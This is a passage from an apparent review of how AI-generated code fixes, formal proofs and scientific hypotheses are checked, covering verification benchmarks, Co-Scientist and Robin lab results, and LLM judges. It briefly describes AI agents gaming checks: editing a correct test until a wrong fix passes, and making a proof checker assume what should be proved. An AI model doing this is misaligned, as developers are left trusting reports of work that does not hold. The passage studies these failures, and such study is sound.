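These 22 tests are only 8% of the sample, but that understates the problem because most of the other tests didn't compile or were otherwise faulty, so they could not have reassured anyone. A developer would be reassured by a test that fails before the model's fix and passes after it. Judging by the paper's counts, at least a fifth of such tests supported a fix that was incomplete or behaved differently from the developers' fix.

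The models in this study are from 2025, and current agents can run their tests and repair those that don't compile. But running the tests on the agent's own fix would not expose a misunderstanding shared by the tests and the fix. It could make things worse if the agent edits a correct test until its wrong fix passes.

A better check is to run the tests on fixes that someone else wrote. Li and colleagues had three agents each write a fix and a set of tests, then ran each agent's tests on the others' fixes. A separate AI reviewer compared the tests with the task's requirements, and the agents corrected their work. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the tests correctly judged all ten solutions on 28% of tasks, up from 21%. Automatically refining the agents' instructions, using other tasks, raised this to 32%. The results for Kimi K3 were similar. All three agents ran on the same model, so they may still have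 shared some misunderstandings.

### What a formal proof settles

Unlike tests, a formal proof can cover every possible input, but it needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker verifies the proof.

Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers, and the specification says that its output $b_1, \dots, b_n$ must be in order:

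$$b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_n$$

One way to sort a list of numbers is to take them one at a time and insert each into its place among those already sorted. The proof shows that the sorted part is in order at the start and that each insertion keeps it in order, so the whole list is in order at the end, however long it is.

But a program that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3 also meets this specification, and its proof is even easier. The specification doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Adding that requirement would rule out this program.

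A checked proof shows that a program meets its specification, so the false acceptance rate measured against the specification is zero. But the proof doesn't show that the specification describes what people wanted. A specification can also omit difficult inputs, for example by requiring a sorted result only for lists without repeated numbers.

Mistakes in specifications are common enough to matter. Xie and colleagues found 60 faulty specifications in their own benchmark. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an audit by the AI company Harmonic that found errors in 10% of another benchmark's specifications, although its developers had used tests to validate them. For some of their hardest tasks, Zhao and colleagues dropped one requirement at a time to confirm that each was needed. This can show that a requirement matters, but not that the list of requirements is complete.

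### Code, proofs and specifications

*AlgoVeri* gives models a specification for each of 77 textbook algorithms and has them write the program and the proof in three proof systems. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, whereas in Lean the model has to guide the proof step by step. An LLM judge then checks whether the program uses the algorithm named in the task. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Gemini 3 Flash completed with up to 15 rounds of corrections.

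| Proof system | Checker accepted the program | Judge also accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 55.8 | 40.3 |
| Verus | 26.0 | 24.7 |
| Lean | 9.1 | 7.8 |

Some of the programs that the judge rejected lacked a real proof because they made the checker assume what they were supposed to prove. A project can prevent this by forbidding such assumptions, as Xie and colleagues did. Other rejected programs came with a real proof but used a simpler algorithm than the task required. For example, a model might leave out a step that makes the program faster but doesn't change its answers. The proof was still valid because the specification didn't cover speed.

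In *VeriContest*, the median program has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof. Even when given the correct program and specification, GPT-5.5 rarely wrote a valid proof on its first attempt. On a subset of 200 problems, it proved 20.5% with ten independent attempts at each and 48.5% when it could revise its proof ten times using the checker's error messages. Repeated attempts can't lower precision as they do with an imperfect checker, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs however often the model tries.

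Models can also learn from the checker during training. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues rewarded models according to how much of the specification they proved, and penalised them for changing the specification or assuming what they had to prove. On a held-out part of DafnyBench, a collection of programs with specifications, a model wrote both a program and a valid proof for 93.5% of tasks, up from 66.1%.

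A model gets no comparable feedback when its specification is wrong. In *VeriContest*, Claude Opus 4.7 got only 27% of specifications right, which was the second-best result but less than half of GPT-5.5's share. As proofs get easier to produce, writing the right specification is likely to become the main difficulty.

### Proofs for real bug fixes

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. AI agents wrote a specification for each task using the issue, the tests and the developers' patch. The agents then proved that a translation of the developers' fix met the specification, and the researchers confirmed that the buggy version failed the same check.

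In one task, a Matplotlib bug cut off part of some histograms because the program calculated the plot's edges from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every point to lie within the edges and each edge to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a huge plot with the data in one corner would also pass.

The researchers then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8:

| What the model had to work with | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
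|---|---|
| The issue and the project | 85.0% |
| The same, plus a proof checker and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The same as in the first row, plus the places that needed changing | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a proof checker | 94.0–96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The ranges cover three proof systems. A correct formal specification helped a lot, but its English version helped just as much, so the benefit probably came from knowing what the developers wanted. The agents that wrote the specifications had seen the developers' patch and tests, so they could settle questions that the issue left open. A maintainer with a new bug would have to settle such questions without that help.

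Writing its own specification didn't help the model, probably because the specifications were incomplete. In a separate test of specification writing, a panel of LLM auditors accepted only 56% of the model's specifications. The most common fault, in about 42% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of what the issue required. When the model wrote specifications alongside its patches, the auditors rejected 92% of those whose patch failed the hidden tests and 51% of those whose patch passed. A model that misunderstands an issue can therefore prove that a wrong fix meets a specification with the same error, just as it can write a test that the wrong fix passes.

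Ma, Mikek and colleagues also had LLM auditors search for tests that Opus 4.8's patch failed and the developers' patch passed. The auditors found one for about 32% of the patches that had passed the hidden tests. This is close to the 30% of patches for which PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour. As in that study, some of the differences may be acceptable, so 32% probably overestimates the share of wrong patches.

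The researchers conclude that only formal specifications close this gap. Of the patches written from the English specification, 80.0% passed the hidden tests and matched the developers' patch wherever the auditors looked, while 93.6–95.0% of those written from a formal specification passed the tests and the proof checker. But a formal specification might leave some behaviour open, so a patch could meet it and still differ from the developers' patch. The comparison would be fairer if the auditors had searched both groups for differences.

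The proof systems can't handle a whole Python project, so a proof about a real fix covers a translation of the changed functions and assumes certain facts about the functions they call. The proof therefore also depends on how well the translation matches the project's code. Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested the assumed facts on many inputs, compared the translated reference fixes with the real code on at least 100,000 inputs each, and had LLM auditors look for discrepancies. These checks can miss rare cases. Some changes also don't suit this kind of specification. Of 266 larger tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 22 failed in every proof system, mostly because the patch only renamed or moved code.

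In the training experiment, the share of held-out *SWE-Proof* tasks for which Ma, Zhang and colleagues' model wrote a translated program and a valid proof rose from 56.3% to 100%. When the model also had to submit a patch for the project, the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 59.6% to 72.5%. A project that accepts fixes with proofs would still have to run its tests on the actual patch, because the patch can still fail when the proof about the translated program is valid.

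## How often have AI-generated hypotheses held up in experiments?

Researchers have to test claims about living cells in a laboratory, because no proof checker can settle them. Papers on two systems that propose such claims, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. The systems' best-known proposals concern leukaemia, liver scarring, the spread of genes between bacteria, and macular degeneration. About half of the single drugs and targets that researchers tested for leukaemia and liver scarring worked. But there were only 11 of them, people helped choose them, and the tests used cells or miniature organs, not animals or patients.

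### How Co-Scientist ranks ideas

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language. A generation agent then searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, partly by simulating debates among experts. A reflection agent discards obviously flawed hypotheses without searching, looks up related papers for the rest, and can break a hypothesis into its assumptions and check each one separately. A false assumption counts against the hypothesis only if the main idea depends on it.

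A ranking agent runs a tournament, comparing two hypotheses at a time and updating their *Elo ratings*. In this scoring method from chess, beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200. The agent compares top-ranked hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns and gives lower-ranked ones a shorter comparison. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or repairs the best ideas and enters the results as new hypotheses. Another agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions.

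According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the system uses most of its computing to verify hypotheses, but it does this by checking them against papers and databases. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0, so the same model wrote and judged the hypotheses. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped least in this arrangement. Gottweis and colleagues report that across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system worked on them longer. A hypothesis gets a high rating by winning many of the system's own comparisons, so the rating doesn't show that it is true.

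### How Robin uses laboratory data

In Robin, an agent called Crow writes short summaries of the literature, Falcon writes a long report on each proposed drug, and Finch writes and runs the code that analyses the laboratory data. Scientists still do the experiments, upload the results and tell Finch what type of analysis to run.

In the macular degeneration work, an instrument measured the light from each cell, and Finch had to pick out the readings from single, living cells before comparing the drugs. These choices vary between human analysts and between Finch's own runs, so Robin can run Finch ten times on the same data and look for findings that most runs share. In the follow-up experiment on the ROCK blocker Y-27632, Finch found that the drug made the gene ABCA1, which helps cells pump out fats, about three times as active.

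Agreement between runs can't rule out a mistake they all make. Robin's original 7.5-fold figure for ripasudil did not hold up. BestHub's *Robin Integrates 550 Papers in 30 min, Closing the AI‑Driven Research Loop*, a summary of the *Nature* version, gives about 1.89-fold, which is close to the result of the human analysis.

### What the experiments found

The table counts a drug or target as a success if it had the intended effect in the laboratory.

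| Question | Proposed | Who chose what to test | Tested | Worked | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs | 30 top-ranked drugs | Oncologists | 5 | 3 | One non-leukaemia cell line |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | A ranked list | Experts | 3 | 1 | The same cell line |
| Liver fibrosis targets | Top-ranked hypotheses | Experts | 3 | 2 | Untreated tissue, and two targets that a scientist chose |
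| Bacterial gene transfer | Ranked explanations | Co-Scientist's ranking | 1 | 1 | The laboratory's unpublished results |
| Macular degeneration, first round | 30 drugs | The team took Robin's top five | 5 | At least 1 | Cells given only the solvent |
| Macular degeneration, second round | More drugs | The team | 10 | At least 1 | Cells given only the solvent |

#### Leukaemia

Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against 34 types of cancer. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists picked five of the 30 top-ranked suggestions, based on how each drug was likely to act on the disease. Three of the five slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. The most potent was binimetinib, a melanoma drug, which worked at very low concentrations in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. It took much higher concentrations to have the same effect on non-leukaemia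 cells.

In an earlier trial, binimetinib alone did little for heavily treated leukaemia patients whose cancer had a particular type of mutation and had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients, a group that trial didn't test. Still, a strong effect on cells is weak evidence that a drug will help patients.

In a harder test, the system had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and it received no expert feedback while doing so. Experts then chose three of its suggestions, and one, KIRA6, slowed the growth of the cells. These are the concentrations of KIRA6 that halved growth, so a lower number means a stronger effect:

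| Cell line | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and TK6. However, NOMO-1 was barely more sensitive than TK6, and the other two leukaemia lines needed about five and ten times as much of the drug as TK6 did. A dose that slowed those cancers would probably harm healthy cells too, if TK6 is a fair guide. KIRA6 succeeded in one of the four leukaemia lines if success means harming the cancer much more than other cells. The paper describes the other two drugs as having limited effect on MOLM-13, which was also the line least sensitive to KIRA6.

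The researchers also tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed. In MOLM-13 cells, most combinations worked better than the drugs' separate effects would suggest. In KG-1a cells, the results were mixed, and some drugs weakened each other's effects.

#### Liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is scarring that builds up after long-term damage. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist, an AI system, how changes in the way cells package and mark their DNA might contribute to it. The system suggested blocking three proteins, HDAC, BRD4 and DNMT1. For comparison, one of the researchers reviewed the literature and chose two other targets.

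The team tested drugs against all five targets in *organoids*, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells. A growth factor made the organoids scar, and the cells that produce scar tissue glowed, so the researchers could measure the scarring as it developed. Drugs against HDAC and BRD4 prevented scarring without poisoning the cells. The drugs against DNMT1 and the scientist's two targets didn't prevent it, and the DNMT1 drug was also toxic. Three other drugs already known to reduce scarring did so in this test too, which confirms that it can detect a real effect.

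Only this one of the four cases compares the system's choices with an expert's. Two of Co-Scientist's three targets succeeded, and neither of the expert's two did. If the two successes had fallen at random among the five targets, both would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. The comparison also involved only one expert. One of that expert's targets, EZH2, had looked promising in two mouse studies, so either the mouse results don't carry over to human tissue or the organoids missed a real effect.

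The researchers added the drugs at the same time as the growth factor that causes scarring, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent new scars. Many patients, however, already have scars when they seek treatment.

#### Macular degeneration

The table gives only a minimum number of successes for Robin, because drugs other than Y-27632 and ripasudil may have had smaller effects. *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version, adds a second successful drug, KL001. BestHub reports that ripasudil also worked at several doses in cells taken directly from human eyes, with no visible toxicity.

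Even the first denominator is uncertain, because two sources describe a protein called MFGE8 differently. In the preprint, it is one of Robin's five candidates. BestHub's summary of the published version describes it as a positive control, a substance researchers include because they expect it to work. If MFGE8 increased swallowing, it would count as a successful hypothesis only under the preprint's description.

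### Why a hit rate needs a denominator

A *hit rate* is the number of successes divided by the number of candidates tested. For the first leukaemia drugs it is 3/5, or 60%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

That rate also reflects the combined work of Co-Scientist and the oncologists, who left 25 of the 30 suggestions untested. Co-Scientist's own hit rate could be anywhere from 10%, if all 25 would have failed, to 93%, if all would have worked. The caption of the paper's overview figure, "All hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist were subsequently verified", isn't true of the list that the oncologists saw, even if "verified" only means "tested".

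The hit rate also depends on what is counted. In the liver study, two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, a hit rate of 67%. Counted by drug, the rate is 80%, because four of the five drugs worked, including three that block the same protein, BRD4. The lower figure is fairer because those three drugs all test the same idea.

The success rate across whole projects is also unknown. Scientists had entered 203 research goals into Co-Scientist by February 2025, while the paper reports laboratory results in three areas. Gottweis and colleagues explain that large-scale testing would take too much time and money, so they picked areas where patients badly need new treatments. That is a reasonable way to look for useful drugs, but it doesn't show how often the system is right on an ordinary question.

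#### Would simpler methods do as well?

Many drugs slow the growth of cells in a dish. If 40% of the drugs an oncologist might plausibly pick would pass the leukaemia test, someone choosing five of them at random would get three or more successes about 32% of the time. If only 20% would pass, the chance falls to about 6%, and three out of five becomes fairly good evidence that the system helped. We don't know the actual pass rate, so we can't tell how strong the evidence is.

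One way to find the baseline is *screening*, which means testing a large collection of drugs with no hypothesis about any of them. *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* (Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for finding substances that make human retinal cells swallow fragments of light-sensitive cells, which is close to the test Robin originally suggested. Running Robin's drugs and a random selection from a drug library through the same test would show how much the literature search adds.

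A fair trial of any of these systems would test candidates drawn at random from the system's full list alongside experts' choices and randomly chosen drugs, without telling the experimenters which was which. The published leukaemia and macular degeneration results include the number of drugs tested, but not the hit rate of an expert or a simple screen. Both systems also used models that are now old (Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7), so current models might do considerably better.

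### Predicting a result or recovering a known one

An AI system *recovers* an answer if somebody already has it and *predicts* the answer if nobody does. Both can be evidence of ability, but scientists learn something new only from a prediction, and a recovered answer may have leaked to the system through the question or the literature.

The bacterial case is a recovery because the laboratory that posed the question already had the answer (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Towards an AI co-scientist*). Co-Scientist produced that answer in two days and ranked it first. The laboratory could check the system's answer without running another experiment.

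Critics objected that earlier papers had pointed to the answer. Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* in March 2025 that the same laboratory had published a 2023 paper on how these mobile pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and that Co-Scientist had received it. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could only take tails from viruses infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also use tails from outside the cell, which helps explain how it reaches other species. Co-Scientist may have succeeded partly because it did not apply the limit the researchers had assumed.

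José Penadés, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. This description seems fair. Combining scattered findings is useful, and the researchers had missed the connection for some time. But it is easier than finding an answer whose main parts nobody has published, and one success doesn't show how often the system would succeed. Researchers could find out fairly easily by collecting many unpublished results from different laboratories, asking the system about each, and counting the matches.

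Robin's results are a mix of rediscovery and prediction. Its first success, Y-27632, was largely a rediscovery, given the earlier paper on the drug's effect in retinal cells. Ripasudil was a prediction, but a fairly safe one, since it blocks the same enzyme, ROCK, and another group had already tried it on the same type of cell. *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* (2020) discusses macular degeneration as a reason for studying these cells, although its subject is inflammation and not the clearing of debris. The paper doesn't anticipate Robin's specific proposal, but it makes that proposal a smaller step than the phrase "never previously been proposed" suggests. KL001 acts on the body's internal clock instead of on ROCK, so its success may be more surprising than ripasudil's.

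The liver targets are also hard to classify. An outside scientist told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. If so, the organoid experiment confirmed an existing idea in a better model of the human liver, which is worth doing but is weaker evidence that Co-Scientist can find new targets.

### The disputed enzyme system

It can be hard to tell whether an AI has predicted a finding or recovered it when other people's unpublished work is involved. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. Researchers first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists later adapted for editing genes, as an odd pattern of repeated DNA. The new system combines similar repeats with a *reverse transcriptase*, an enzyme that copies RNA into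 DNA.

About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One agent noticed repeats by reading the DNA sequence directly, according to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026). Anthropic wrote that its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

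Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the finding was new. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, describes how the team had also shared its unpublished research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

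In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report, Hunt (2026) writes that Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying. Mestre thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If they had, the discovery would be weaker evidence of what the agents can do without expert direction.

The dispute is about who found the system first and how, not whether it exists. If the two groups worked independently, their agreement makes the pattern more likely to be real and is good evidence that the agents can pick out something experts consider important. Outsiders can't easily confirm that independence, because it depends on Anthropic's account of its training data and on how much its scientists steered the search.

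As of early October, Anthropic had a new candidate for study, but nobody had established what the system does. Its resemblance to CRISPR suggests that it might be useful, but repeated DNA next to an enzyme could have other functions. An experiment would have to show what the enzyme does in a living cell before this could count as a successful hypothesis.

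## Can good hypotheses be told from bad ones before the experiment?

Robin proposed 30 drugs for macular degeneration in its first round, and the team tested five. Someone has to make such a choice whenever ideas are much easier to produce than to test. Even in AI research, where an experiment mostly means writing and running code, testing one idea took a researcher 103 hours on average in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025).

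Before an experiment, people or models can judge four qualities of a hypothesis:

| Quality | Question | What could show that the judgement was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Does it add something to what is known? | An earlier paper with the same idea |
| Feasibility | Could someone design a workable experiment to test it? | A failed attempt to run one |
| Soundness | Would the planned experiment answer the question? | A flaw in the design, such as a missing comparison |
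| Probability | Is it likely to be true? | The result |

Most studies of such judgements compare a model's verdict with experts' opinions, and only a few compare it with results.

### Scientists rate AI hypotheses about their own papers

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of expert opinion. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the research question, the background and the authors' hypotheses from each one. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the question and background alone. The researchers discarded any background or question that was too similar to the authors' hypotheses.

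The researchers invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 took part. Each rated five AI-generated hypotheses about their own paper from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue them. After removing careless and incomplete responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. The 6% who took part resembled the other invitees in career age, output and citations, though they may have been more interested in AI.

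#### Predictions of no effect

Every statistical test has a null hypothesis, so Bao and colleagues counted only cases where "no effect" was the actual prediction. In one example, the study's researchers predicted that changing the mix of political content in people's social media feeds for six months would not change how much they disliked the other party. GPT-4o predicted that more content from the other side would reduce the dislike. OpenAI's o3 predicted that it would reduce dislike among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

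Authors predicted no effect in 0.8% of papers. All 26 models did so less often, and nearly all of them did so in under 0.4% of papers. When the authors had predicted no effect, there was a 90.6% chance that none of the models did. Giving the models the paper's introduction or access to the web did not close the gap. A likely cause is that journals rarely publish null results, so the models' training data contains few of them.

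The difference affects fewer than one paper in a hundred, and some authors may have had preliminary results that the models lacked. But a laboratory that gets its hypotheses from a model will rarely see one predicting that an expected effect is absent, and later checks cannot select such a hypothesis if nobody has proposed it.

Bao and colleagues also looked at 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with at least one null statement had been rising, but fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI may have contributed to the drop, but the abstracts don't show who used it or whether a null statement began as a prediction or a result.

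### LLM judges and the authors' ratings

Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research) rated the same hypotheses on the same scales. The correlation between their ratings and the authors' never exceeded 0.35. At 0.35, a judge's ratings account for only about 12% of the variation in the authors'.

The main problem was that the judges scored almost every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the authors gave weak ones very low marks. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores hardly helped. Some of the disagreement may come from authors who rate everything harshly. Only one author rated each hypothesis, so the survey doesn't show how well two experts would have agreed.

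The judges also rated the AI hypotheses as more novel. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini's averages were 6.67 and 4.36. The two groups scored about the same on feasibility and probability. The authors rated only AI hypotheses, so we can't tell from the survey whether the judges were wrong. Human reviewers in Si and colleagues' research also rated AI ideas as more novel, at least until someone had carried them out.

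#### A judge trained on the ratings

Bao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to predict which of two hypotheses an author had rated higher. The model gives each hypothesis a score *r*. If the author preferred hypothesis *a* to hypothesis *b*, training tries to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b) - \lambda m\big)$$

where *σ* is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, *m* is the gap between the author's two ratings, and *λ* sets how much that gap matters. The loss is small when the preferred hypothesis scores well above the other, and a larger gap in the ratings demands a larger gap in the scores.

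The table shows how often each judge picked the hypothesis that the author had rated higher, in percent. Guessing would get 50%.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rating each separately | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each separately | 43 | 41 | 55 |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| Trained model, biology | 69 | 62 | 67 |
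| Trained model, social science | 64 | 62 | 67 |

Some judges did worse than guessing, probably because they often gave both hypotheses nearly the same rating. Comparing the two hypotheses directly worked better, but the judges' choices changed when the researchers swapped the order or asked which was worse instead of which was better.

The trained model also beat a human benchmark of 61%, the rate at which two independent conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers assessed whole papers and the model predicted one author's view of short hypotheses.

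#### What the ratings leave out

Nobody tested the hypotheses in the survey, so a perfect score would only mean that the model had learned the authors' opinions. Authors rated AI hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to pursue them. The trained model receives the author's hypotheses along with the pair it has to judge, so some of its accuracy may come from measuring resemblance. A laboratory that used it to choose experiments might end up running more experiments like the ones it already runs.

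The authors also knew that the hypotheses came from AI. Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to pursue the hypotheses, although both groups rated the quality about the same.

### Newer judges

The three LLM judges in the survey are old, and recent ones seem to agree with experts much more. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 AI-generated research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, compared with 0.57 between the experts themselves. The correlation for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, was 0.43. Soundness was the hardest quality to agree on, and the only one on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

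*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports a similar result for 50 research proposals. Two experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other, and the three best LLM judges' scores correlated at 0.51–0.59 with the experts' average. A third expert as good as the first two should reach about 0.63 against that average, because averaging two scores reduces noise. The judges were probably a little worse than another expert, but with 50 proposals the difference could be chance.

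Both studies set an easier task than Bao and colleagues did, because the ideas they compared came from several systems of different quality, while each author in the survey compared five hypotheses about the same question. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Two experts who compared how non-obvious research questions were agreed 60% of the time, but agreement between an expert and an LLM judge fell as low as 22%.

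### Would the planned experiment answer the question?

An unsound experiment wastes money even if the hypothesis is true. For example, a machine-learning researcher might test a method on its training data or compare it only with weak alternatives. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such flaws in a research plan.

The researchers started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose reviewers had scored each paper for soundness. They kept papers whose reviewers agreed closely and left out those with middling scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments without the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

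Twelve models judged each proposal twice, once with a standard prompt that asked for a structured assessment and once with a strict prompt that also told them to reject a proposal unless the idea and experiments were clearly strong. The table gives the percentages of unsound and sound proposals that each model accepted.

| Model | Standard: unsound accepted | Standard: sound accepted | Strict: unsound accepted | Strict: sound accepted |
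|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0 | 99.4 | 60.7 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0 | 96.1 | 10.9 | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8 | 97.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0 | 91.8 | 19.9 | 36.2 |

GPT-5.4 was the best of the 12 models at separating sound proposals from unsound ones with the standard prompt, but it rejected every proposal when given the strict prompt.

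Neither prompt makes a useful filter on average. In this pool, 58% of the proposals are sound. By the precision formula, if a checker had the average rates, 63% of the proposals it accepted would be sound with the standard prompt and 72% with the strict one, but the strict prompt would reject almost two thirds of the sound proposals. If only a tenth of proposals were sound, precision would be 12% with the standard prompt and 17% with the strict one.

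The same strict instruction also affected some models much more than others, so a developer can't know its effect without testing it on labelled examples.

The conference's reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their judgement of the plan. To check this, 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, one researcher per proposal. With the standard prompt, the models still accepted 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

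The models did detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues edited 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's acceptance rate fell from 77% to 1%. Searching the literature helped less, and a system that did so still accepted 65.7% of unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

### Checking a hypothesis against the literature

Another way to judge a hypothesis is to check whether published findings support its reasoning. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called TruthHypo to test this. It uses PubTator, a database of relations between genes, diseases and chemicals that software has extracted from papers.

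The researchers treated relations between two items, such as a chemical and a gene, as known if they were published before 2023 and as discoveries if they were published after the start of 2024. They kept a discovery only if several papers reported it and the two items had no earlier link. In each of 2,024 questions, a model gets two items and predicts whether one increases the other, decreases it or has no relation to it. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, answered 62% correctly from memory and 67% when given the older papers and relations.

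KnowHD checks the model's reasoning by splitting it into single claims and looking for each one in the pre-2023 literature and database. The score is the share of claims it finds support for. On the questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini was right 61% of the time overall and 73% of the time when the score was above 80%. Choosing the best-supported of five answers raised its accuracy across all the questions from 59.9% to 63.4%.

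The check therefore gives some evidence of whether a hypothesis is true, but it favours hypotheses that follow from what scientists already believe. A step in the reasoning that nobody has published counts as unsupported, even if it is correct. Such a check might have marked down Co-Scientist's explanation of how DNA spreads between bacteria, which went beyond a limit that the laboratory had assumed.

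The benchmark's labels have the same bias. "No relation" means only that the database contains none, so a model that correctly predicts an undiscovered relation is marked wrong. Xiong and colleagues also tested KnowHD on 54 pairs of free-form hypotheses, again comparing it with opinions. Experts thought the better-supported hypothesis was more likely to be true 59% of the time.

### Ratings before and after the work

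Si and colleagues tested how well experts can judge a research idea before anyone has tried it. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea for a new way of prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones other reviewers had given the ideas alone.

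These are the average scores out of 10:

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their final scores were lower. The final differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. It does show that the early scores were too high for the AI ideas. Anyone who had used those scores to choose projects would have favored the AI ideas without getting better results on average.

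Part of the reason is that reviewers tend to assume an untested idea will work. One wrote that an AI idea would be a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". After the experiments, reviewers could see that a method barely improved on a simple prompt, or that the researcher had compared it with too few alternatives. Six AI ideas also called for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

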